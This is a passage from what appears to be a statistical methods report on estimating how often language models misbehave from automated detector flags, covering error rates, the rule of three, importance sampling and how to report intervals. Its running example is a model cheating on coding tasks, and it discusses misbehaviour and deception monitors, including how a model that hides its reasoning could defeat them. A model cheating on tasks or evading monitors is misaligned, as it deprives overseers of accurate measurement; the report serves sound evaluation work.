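Labelling outputs from the new model is the most reliable solution, and it can take much less work than a full validation. In the reversal example, about 253 of the second model's 350 flags are correct (72%) if the borrowed error rates hold, but only about 153 (44%) if specificity has fallen to 98%. Reviewers who read 50 randomly chosen flags would confirm about 36 in the first case and 22 in the second. That is usually enough to distinguish the two cases, whereas measuring specificity on outputs without the behaviour would take thousands of labels.

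Reviewers learn little about sensitivity from reading flagged outputs, so they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. Fiedler points out that evaluators already need labels from each model to check whether error rates carry over, so sharing the rates saves less work than expected. It saves more once evaluators have shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a particular set of models.

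An evaluator who can't get new labels can widen the ranges for sensitivity and specificity, using results from earlier models to decide by how much. Suppose the same detector had false-positive rates of 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.5% on five earlier models. If the new model comes from the same population as these models, and the rates follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction range for its false-positive rate runs from 0% to about 2.0%. With a flag rate of 3.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, that range puts prevalence between 1.7% and 3.9%. If sensitivity could be as low as 60%, the upper end rises to 5.8%. The Bayesian version treats models as Gelman and Carpenter treated laboratories, with error rates that vary around a common average. Neither version helps if the new model differs from all the earlier ones, for example because it has learned to hide its reasoning.

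The remaining option is to claim less. Fiedler advises evaluators to do this when the checks on a judge look bad, rather than choose the method that gives the most favourable estimate. Publishing only the flag rates avoids relying on borrowed error rates, as long as nobody ranks the models by flag rate. In Fiedler's biology test, the uncorrected scores also put the models in the wrong order. In the reversal example, an evaluator with no labels from the second model can report that the detector flagged 3.5% of that model's outputs and 3.0% of the first model's, but can't say which model shows the behaviour more often.

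## Rare behaviours and results with no flags

A small error in specificity does the most damage when a behaviour is rare, because nearly every output is then a possible false flag. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and an evaluator runs a detector with 90% sensitivity on a million outputs. The detector correctly flags about 90 of the 100 outputs with the behaviour. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

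| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 10,000 | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 0.019% | 47% |
| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 0.010% | 90% |

With a specificity of 99.9%, the flag rate is eleven times the true rate.

### The upper limit when a detector flags nothing

Take a perfect detector first. If prevalence is θ, the chance that none of n independent outputs shows the behaviour is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

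(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

For small θ, the solution is −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. With 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.03%. An evaluator can choose another confidence level, an option that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes as useful for pilot trials. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, so that end is about 3.7/n.

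Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant had. The rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because the upper limit depends only on the size of the trial. Similarly, a test of 100 outputs with no flags gives an upper limit of 3%, which is no reason to think the behaviour is common.

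*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. For a detector, thoroughness means sensitivity. The detector correctly flags a share Se·θ of all outputs, and false positives can only add to the flags. The chance of seeing no flags is therefore at most (1 − Se·θ)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

θ ≤ 3/(n·Se)

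If a detector flags none of 10,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 0.033% at a sensitivity of 90% and 0.15% at 20%. This bound is cautious because it ignores false positives, and allowing for them would lower it.

Sensitivity is itself an estimate. To keep the combined risk of error to 5%, the evaluator can allow 2.5% for the flags and 2.5% for the sensitivity. The 3 then becomes 3.7, and the lower end of the exact 95% interval for sensitivity replaces Se. These are the limits for 10,000 outputs with no flags:

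| Cases caught in validation | Limit if sensitivity is exact | Limit with uncertain sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.033% | 0.045% |
| 20 of 100 | 0.15% | 0.29% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0 of 23 | None | None |

A sensitivity of 20% measured on ten cases supports a limit ten times as high as the simple formula suggests.

No flags can also mean the detector has stopped working. If the running example's detector raised no flags instead of the expected 100 or so false ones, something must have changed since validation, and the evaluator could no longer rely on the measured sensitivity either. Running the detector on a few outputs known to show the behaviour would reveal a simple fault.

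The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. If 10,000 outputs come from 100 prompts, and the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, the evaluator has in effect tested 100 outputs and the limit is 3%. Rewording a prompt can greatly change how often the behaviour appears. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of giving a harmful answer of about one in a million, compared with 19% for the worst rewording of that request.

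### A quality gate that missed every defect

*Catching One in Five* studies an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages from randomly chosen scenarios, such as a large group order or a cancellation. A language-model judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and an automated gate passed or failed it.

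To measure what the gate missed, reviewers read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls. They recorded a fault as a "pattern" only if it recurred. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 patterns, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so its recall on those defects was 0%, with an interval of 0% to 14%.

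If the gate had been a perfect detector, failing none of the 100 conversations would have put an upper limit of 3% on the defect rate. But the data are consistent with a sensitivity of zero, in which case the formula gives no limit. The paper's table of recall figures also includes "0/100" conversations, with an upper limit of 3.7%. That is a limit on how often the gate fails a conversation, not on its recall or on the share of conversations with defects.

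The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scores did not affect the result. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or cart contents. The judge had no category for such faults and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations.

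In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121 (32%), all because the agent had returned no response. That flag rate was as uninformative about ordering mistakes as a rate of zero.

The independent human labels that the paper calls for can come from conversations other than those under test. If a validation set had shown that the gate's sensitivity was at least 20%, and this had also been true for the tested conversations, finding no failures in 10,000 of them would have supported an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate.

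The paper also warns against using its recall figures as the sensitivity in the Rogan–Gladen formula, although it does so itself for a rough illustration. The recall figures count patterns, but the formula needs a sensitivity measured in the same units as the flag rate, such as turns. Suppose a fault occurs in 30 turns, and a detector has a 10% chance of catching each occurrence. It has a 96% chance of catching at least one, so an evaluator who counts patterns would probably record the fault as caught, even though the detector misses about 90% of the turns. Recall by pattern can also be lower than sensitivity by turn, if the few patterns that a detector catches are the most common ones.

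Human review misses defects too. When two people separately labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them had missed a defect. The scenarios contained many of the faults that the gate is worst at catching, so its recall on real orders may be higher.

### The lowest prevalence a detector can establish

The rule of three also applies to false positives. If a detector wrongly flags none of 500 validation outputs without the behaviour, its measured specificity is 100%, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Suppose it then flags 40 of 10,000 outputs, a rate of 0.4%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence is 0.44%, yet all 40 flags could be false. Any flag rate below 0.6% is compatible with zero prevalence. The Santa Clara antibody survey had the same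 problem.

More validation labels lower this floor, but slowly. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to label 30,000 outputs without the behaviour, and the detector would have to flag none of them. If it flagged one, they would need about 47,000, and if it flagged two, about 63,000. The floor would still be as high as the prevalence the evaluator wants to establish. Lowering it to a tenth of that would take 300,000 labels, again with no flags.

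Reading the flagged outputs takes much less time than labelling a validation set. Suppose prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 1 in 10,000, and sensitivity is 90%. In 100,000 outputs, the detector raises about 19 flags, of which 9 are correct. At two minutes per output, reviewers need about 40 minutes to read the flagged outputs, compared with 1,000 hours to label 30,000 validation outputs. With nine confirmed cases, the lower end of the 95% interval for the model's rate is about 0.004%, whatever the detector's error rates are. If sensitivity is at least 80%, the upper end is about 0.021%.

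The upper end still depends on a sensitivity (Se) measured elsewhere. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs would remove this dependence, but reviewers would again have to read 30,000 of them and find no cases to limit the rate of missed cases among them to 1 in 10,000. If reviewers reject every flag, the evaluator can use the limit of 3/(n·Se), as if the detector had flagged nothing.

Dobi and colleagues normally publish Pinterest's uncorrected rates, but correct them when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.1%, checking whether it does would take about 30,000 labels. They also treat a sudden rise in a rare category as suspect, so they relabel the same posts and send the flagged posts that most influence the estimate to experts. The experts usually find that the false positives are borderline rather than harmless.

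False positives can also accumulate when evaluators sample the same prompt many times. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With random sampling, the judge flagged at least one of the 10,000 answers for 74% of the requests. A false-positive rate of 0.013% would produce the same result even if every answer were harmless.

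False flags probably don't explain the whole result, because the same judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers to only 18% of the requests. If the judge's false-positive rate was similar for every request, it was at most about 0.002% on Olmo's answers. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers, and people could settle this by reading a sample of the Llama answers it flagged.

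### Two limits from OpenAI

Williams and colleagues tried to set a limit on misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't already tracking. An automated audit searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They had registered in advance the hypothesis that no new type would be as common as about 0.003%. The threshold comes from four steps:

1. Assume that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times in the sample.
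2. Assume that there are at most ten new types, and divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, which leaves 0.5% for each.
3. Find how common a type must be for its chance of appearing fewer than ten times to be only 0.5%. The expected number of appearances has to be 20.
4. Divide 20 by 700,000, which gives 0.00286%.

The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004%, but only for a single behaviour chosen in advance and a perfect detector. OpenAI's threshold of 0.00286% applies to each type separately, so ten types just below it could add up to nearly 0.03%. A single type at the threshold would still produce about 29,000 cases in a billion replies.

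The missing number is the audit's sensitivity, the share of occurrences it recognises. The evidence for it is a retrospective test in which the audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit recognised only 20% of occurrences and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would rise to 0.014%. No number of conversations would support an upper limit on how often a type of misbehaviour occurs if the audit can't recognise it at all.

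The GPT-5.5 system card has less information. OpenAI took internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each redo the final turn, and ran its severity monitor on the results. The monitor gave a rating of 3 in 0.01% of cases for both models and never gave a 4, the highest rating. OpenAI doesn't state the number of sessions in its description of the test, so readers can't calculate a limit. The result would mean different things at different sample sizes:

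| Sessions per model | Severity-3 flags at 0.01% | 95% interval for the severity-3 flag rate | Severity-4 limit, perfect monitor | Severity-4 limit, 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.002% to 0.029% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 120,000 | 12 | 0.005% to 0.017% | 0.0025% | 0.005% |

The last row uses the size of a similar experiment in which Williams and colleagues replayed roughly 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They don't say whether the card's figures come from the same sample. Even with 12 flags for each model, one model's true flag rate could be more than twice the other's.

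Calculating the severity-4 limit also requires knowing the monitor's sensitivity to severity-4 cases, but the real transcripts that OpenAI used to measure recall were all at or near severity 3. The monitor could have rated a severity-4 case as a 3. Each model had about a dozen severity-3 flags, so reviewers could read them all to check for this and remove false positives. OpenAI treats the results as additional evidence that GPT-5.5 rarely misbehaves severely in internal use. This interpretation is reasonable for the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor can detect, but the figures don't support a numerical limit.

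### Sampling where the behaviour is more likely

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 100 of a million outputs show a behaviour. A fast automated score marks 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 80 of the 100. People then label 1,000 random outputs from the suspicious group and 1,000 from the rest. They find about 8 cases in the suspicious group, each representing 10 outputs in that group. They will probably find none in the other group, so the estimate is about 80 per million, close to the true 100. A simple random sample of 2,000 outputs would most likely contain no cases.

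The method's weakness is in the large group, where each labelled output represents 990 others. Reviewers have about a 2% chance of finding a case there. The method is right on average, but if they do find one, the estimate jumps to about 1,070 per million, which is ten times too high. The method also gives a higher upper limit when reviewers find no cases. If they find none in 1,000 labels from the large group, the rate there could still be as high as about 0.3%, whereas finding none in a simple random sample of 2,000 would limit the overall rate to 0.15%.

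Pinterest uses a continuous version. Dobi and colleagues choose posts with a probability that rises with their views and a risk score, then weight each post by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but made the weights so uneven that the effective sample size was 8% of the number of labels. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines separate groups with weighting inside each group, partly to protect against badly calibrated scores.

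Angell and colleagues change the model instead of the choice of prompts. They adjust its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 200 times as often as the original, that answer counts as 1/200 of a case. Their results matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

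This requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The prompts also came from fixed test sets, so the results don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is too few to check the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. The method searches for prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and a fifth of those reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method estimated rates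 of extremely long replies with as few as 200 queries. It needs a graded measure of severity, so a yes-or-no detector isn't enough. The prompts are also artificial strings of words built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

This weighting doesn't remove a detector's false positives. If an automated judge labels the outputs, weighting gives a more precise estimate of the judge's flag rate, but a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of outputs still can't establish a prevalence of 0.01%. People have to check the flagged outputs, especially those with the largest weights. Weighting also can't correct for situations missing from the original conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with new abilities, which may fail in ways that conversations with an older model would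 never trigger.

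## How to present the result

The 300 flags in the running example have so far produced a flag rate, a corrected estimate, a reviewed count, bounds and a credible interval. These measure slightly different things, so an evaluator has to say which one they are reporting and what assumptions it depends on. Lee and colleagues observe that published evaluations using language-model judges typically give only a single score, without a confidence interval.

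### What the report should contain

A full record of the running example could look like this. The details of the task, detector and labelling are invented, because the example has had no subject until now.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model tries to cheat on a coding task, whether or not it succeeds |
| Population | One attempt at each of 10,000 tasks, chosen at random from a public collection, with the model's default settings |
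| Detector | A language model that scores each attempt from 1 to 10 and flags scores of 5 or more (version and full prompt in an appendix) |
| Test counts | The detector flagged 300 of 10,000 attempts |
| Validation counts | The detector flagged 90 of 100 cheating attempts and 10 of 1,000 honest ones |
| Source of the validation set | Attempts by two earlier models; two people labelled them without seeing the detector's verdicts |
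| Method | Rogan–Gladen estimate with a Lang–Reiczigel interval |
| Result | 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 3.0% |

The model's settings belong in the record because they can change the behaviour. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) just to make results less noisy. The model may behave differently at the new temperature, and the results would then describe a setting that users may never encounter.

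Counts are more useful than percentages because they show how much evidence there is. A sensitivity of 90% could come from 9 cases out of 10 (exact 95% interval 55% to 99.7%) or from 900 out of 1,000 (88% to 92%). With the counts, readers can also try a different interval, combine the results with another study or calculate a figure that the evaluator left out. For example, if the GPT-5 system card had given validation counts for OpenAI's deception monitor instead of only precision and recall, readers could have calculated the monitor's false-positive rate.

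Fiedler ends *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with a reporting checklist, under which evaluators should publish sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a confidence interval, and say whether they measured the error rates on the tested model or took them from another. When they compare two models, they should also publish the difference in J. In the running example, J is 0.89, with an interval of about 0.83 to 0.95.

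A report should give sensitivity and specificity alongside J, because detectors with the same J can produce very different numbers of false positives. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a J of 0.89 and would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 honest attempts. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same J but would wrongly flag about 1,000. When the behaviour is rare, specificity is the most useful of the three figures.

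*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and use the same graders for every model in a comparison. But it does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the subject of this report.

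In the running example, a representative sample of 1,100 outputs would include only about 25 cases. If the detector caught 22 of them, the exact interval for its sensitivity would run from 69% to 97%. Evaluators who add cases from elsewhere should report the counts for those cases separately from those for the random sample.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published draft guidance called AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of its three parts covers how to analyse and report results. The draft applies to automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, but the international network's later guidance still links to the draft.

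### The running example in one table

| Method | Estimate | Range | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.3% | Nothing about the detector, because the range describes flags and not cheating |
| Corrected estimate | 2.2% | 1.4% to 3.0% | The detector's error rates are the same on this model as in validation |
| Review of flagged and unflagged outputs | 2.2% | 2.0% to 2.7% | The reviewers were right and chose the unflagged outputs at random |
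| Bounds | None | 1.3% to 3.1% | Sensitivity is between 82.4% and 95.1%, and specificity between 98.2% and 99.5% |
| Bayesian estimate | 2.2% | 1.3% to 2.9% | The error rates carry over, and the uniform priors are reasonable |

The flag rate has the narrowest range because it leaves out the detector's errors. A reader who compared only the widths would choose the one row that doesn't measure cheating. The other rows overlap heavily, partly because the invented review results agree with the validation set. If the two clearly disagreed in a real evaluation, that would suggest the detector's error rates there differed from those in the validation set.

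An evaluator could report the rows in these words:

- Flag rate: The detector flagged 300 of 10,000 attempts (3.0%, 95% confidence interval 2.7% to 3.3%). This figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases, so it is not an estimate of how often the model cheats.
- Corrected estimate: The model cheats in an estimated 2.2% of attempts (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 3.0%), if the detector makes errors at the same rates on this model as on the 1,100 validation outputs.
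- Review: Reviewers confirmed 200 of the 300 flags and found 2 more cases in a random 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged attempts. The model therefore cheated in at least 2.0% of these 10,000 attempts and, with 97.5% confidence, in no more than 2.7%.
- Bounds: If the detector catches 82.4% to 95.1% of cheating and wrongly flags 0.5% to 1.8% of honest attempts, the model cheats in 1.3% to 3.1% of attempts. Allowing for sampling error in the flag rate widens this to 1.0% to 3.4%.
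- Bayesian estimate: Given the validation results and uniform priors, there is a 95% probability that the model cheats in 1.3% to 2.9% of attempts.

The wording for the review refers to "these 10,000 attempts" because its range covers only the outputs in the test. For the model's behaviour on similar tasks, the range is 1.9% to 2.8%. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for test scores in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-3. They separate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the set. The second has a wider interval because it includes the chance involved in which questions the evaluator chose. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.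 The report doesn't favour either measure for every purpose, but it calls for evaluators to state which one they are using and what statistical model they assume.

### Naming the range

An evaluator can decide what to call a range by considering how it would change with ten times as many outputs and labels of the same kind. If it would shrink towards a single value, it is a confidence interval, or a credible interval if it was calculated using a prior. If a gap would remain because of the evaluator's assumptions, the ends of the range are bounds.

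The running example's bounds show why the answer can be unclear. They use limits for sensitivity and specificity that came from the validation counts, so more labels would narrow those limits. They become bounds in the full sense when the evaluator widens the limits because the detector may work less well on a new model. The report should then give the reason for the extra width, which can't be calculated from the validation counts.

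The two ends of a range can also come from different methods. In the review, the minimum of 2.0% comes from counting confirmed cases and the maximum of 2.7% from a random sample. Calling the whole range "a 95% confidence interval" would hide that the minimum is much more certain.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, an approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller recommends this method for test scores in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for tests with thousands of questions but not for small ones. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and found that the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

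They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays between 0% and 100%. They consider the exact interval valid but wider than it needs to be. These are the three intervals for some of the running example's counts, and for a small sample with no cases:

| Count | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
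| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 2 of 1,000 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The normal approximation fails in the last two rows. Its interval includes negative rates in the second-to-last row and has zero width in the last, despite being based on only 100 outputs. Its upper end is also too low in the second row, which matters because the false-positive rate contributes most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate.

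For rare behaviours, the reliability of the normal interval depends more on the number of flagged outputs than on the total number tested. If a detector flags 3 of 10,000 outputs, the normal 95% interval extends below zero, even though the test is far larger than those Bowyer and colleagues worried about. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.006% to 0.088%.

For an upper limit on a rare behaviour, the table shows little difference between Wilson and exact intervals. To claim a minimum rate, however, an evaluator should use the exact interval. With one case in 1,000, the Wilson interval starts at about 0.018%. If the true rate were just below that, the interval would contain it only when the sample had no cases, which would happen about 84% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so a weakness confined to very low rates would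 hardly affect the averages.

Whatever the method, the report should give both ends of the interval instead of a single margin. The running example's interval extends about 0.9 points below the estimate and 0.8 above it, and the imbalance can be much greater with smaller counts. According to the author checklist at the end of *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates, and should state how they calculated the bars, what they assumed and which sources of variation the bars include.

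### Related outputs

All of these intervals assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the 10,000 outputs were instead 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and that flags on the same task had a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the flag rate is then larger by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

Its interval widens from 2.7%–3.3% to 2.3%–3.7%, and the margin on the corrected estimate grows from 0.79 to 1.08 points.

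Miller found an effect of this size in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. He suggests publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions, so that readers can see how much independent evidence there is. The same applies to the validation set. If all 1,000 honest attempts came from 20 tasks, the measured specificity would be much less certain than if the attempts were independent.

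Evaluators can allow for related outputs by resampling whole tasks, as Kim and colleagues resampled whole papers. The right unit to resample is whatever links the outputs, such as a prompt the model answered several times or a conversation from which the evaluator counted several turns. Fiedler resamples the validation set separately from the test set, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both.

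Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small datasets, resampling gave intervals that were too narrow even when the questions were independent. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every dataset size.

When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators should pair the results by task, because both models tend to do badly on the same ones. In the earlier comparison, the detector flagged 3.89% of one model's outputs and 3.00% of the other's, and the interval for the gap was 0.4 to 1.4 points. If both models had attempted the same tasks and their flags had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 1.2 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Pairing reduces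 only sampling error, so if the detector makes different errors on the two models, the narrower interval will still be centred on the wrong value.

### How many digits to print

The width of the interval determines how many digits are worth printing. The corrected estimate in the running example is 2.247% before rounding, but its standard error is 0.40 points, so the second decimal place is almost meaningless. "2.2% (1.4% to 3.0%)" is precise enough, and readers who want more digits can calculate them from the counts.

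In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. The text presenting this figure gives no interval, number of outputs or grader error rates. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that the live product's conditions are hard to reproduce, but it doesn't give a range to show how much these problems could change the estimate.

The digits can't make up for the missing counts. A single violation in 2,146 outputs also gives 99.9534%. This table shows the sampling error at several test sizes, if the figure is a simple proportion:

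| Outputs | Violations | 95% interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,146 | 1 | 0.001% to 0.26% |
| About 100,000 | 47 | 0.034% to 0.062% |
| 1,000,000 | 466 | 0.042% to 0.051% |

Even with a million outputs, the third decimal place is uncertain. OpenAI would need about 7 billion to make the fourth reliable, and even that many would not correct for the grader's errors or the differences between the simulation and real use.

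Rates of misbehaviour are also easier to compare than rates of compliance. When compliance falls only from 99.95% to 99.90%, violations double from 50 to 100 per 100,000. For this figure, OpenAI could have written that it expected its grader to flag about 50 in every 100,000 replies for harassment, and that half of such forecasts had been wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. An error of that size gives a range of roughly 30 to 70 per 100,000, which includes the 63.4 that the grader later flagged in real conversations. One significant digit would also have been enough to spot a large increase.

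### Drawing the figure

A chart should put the corrected estimate, the review and the bounds on one axis that starts at zero, with the flag rate in a separate panel because it measures something else. The bounds should be a plain bar with no dot in the middle, because nothing in the calculation makes the midpoint more likely than the ends. A line across the chart at any decision threshold shows readers which ranges cross it. A logarithmic axis is clearer for rates that differ by factors of ten or more, but it cannot show zero, so an evaluator who found no cases can mark the upper limit and draw an arrow from it towards lower values.

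### Whether decision-makers need one number

One view is that the evaluator should report a single number rather than a range, because the evaluator knows the data best. A release decision is a yes or a no, and a busy reader may remember only one figure. A reader given a range may also choose whichever part of it suits them.

The evaluator can give a best estimate when there is good evidence for one, but should print the range beside it. Manski and Molinari's objection to single estimates applies here, because an evaluator who prints only "2.2%" has decided for readers that the detector works as well on this model as on earlier ones. Readers who doubt this can't tell how much the answer would change if it were wrong, and two evaluators with the same flags could publish different numbers without anyone seeing that they disagree about the detector. Bounds alone don't give a best estimate, and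 presenting their midpoint as one would make the result look more certain than it is.

Evaluators can probably report uncertainty as a numerical range without losing much of their readers' trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. A numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but had no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using short news texts that expressed uncertainty with ranges or words. Readers' existing beliefs about a topic affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

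Earlier research was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information.

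None of these studies tested people who decide whether to release an AI model, and people can trust a number without understanding it. But the large survey is the best of this evidence, and it gives evaluators little reason to leave out a range. It is also reasonable to trust an uncertain number slightly less.

### Comparing the range with a threshold

A decision-maker who wants one number can use the end of the range that is less favourable to the claim. If the claim is that a behaviour is rare enough, that number is the upper end, which must be below the threshold for the claim to succeed. If the claim is that a model cheats more often than some rate, the number is the lower end.

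Suppose a developer has decided not to release a model that cheats in more than 5% of attempts. The corrected interval, the review, the bounds and the credible interval are all below 5%, so the developer doesn't need to decide which method is best. If the limit were 2.5%, the estimate of 2.2% would be below it, but the upper end of every range would be above it, so the data would not show that the model met the limit.

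A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so the evaluator can use a one-sided interval, as in the rule of three. In the running example, the upper Lang–Reiczigel limit is 2.87% for a one-sided interval and 3.01% for a two-sided one. If the release threshold is 3%, the model would pass with the one-sided interval and fail with the two-sided one. The evaluator therefore has to choose the kind of interval before seeing the result, and should compare the unrounded upper limit with the threshold.

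The threshold has to refer to the same quantity as the result. A rule such as "investigate if the detector flags more than 4% of outputs" needs only the flag rate, as long as the detector stays the same. A limit on how often the model cheats needs one of the other ranges.

This rule will sometimes hold back a model that meets the limit. If the true rate is 2.25% and the limit is 2.5%, the evaluator would need about 100,000 test outputs, 7,200 validation outputs without the behaviour and 200 with it to bring a typical one-sided upper bound down to 2.5%. Whether collecting that much data is worthwhile depends on how much harm the behaviour could do. A decision-maker might reasonably act on the best estimate for a minor fault, but the unfavourable end of the interval is the better guide for a severe one. Using that end also gives developers a reason to pay for more labels, because a poorly measured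 detector makes their model look worse.
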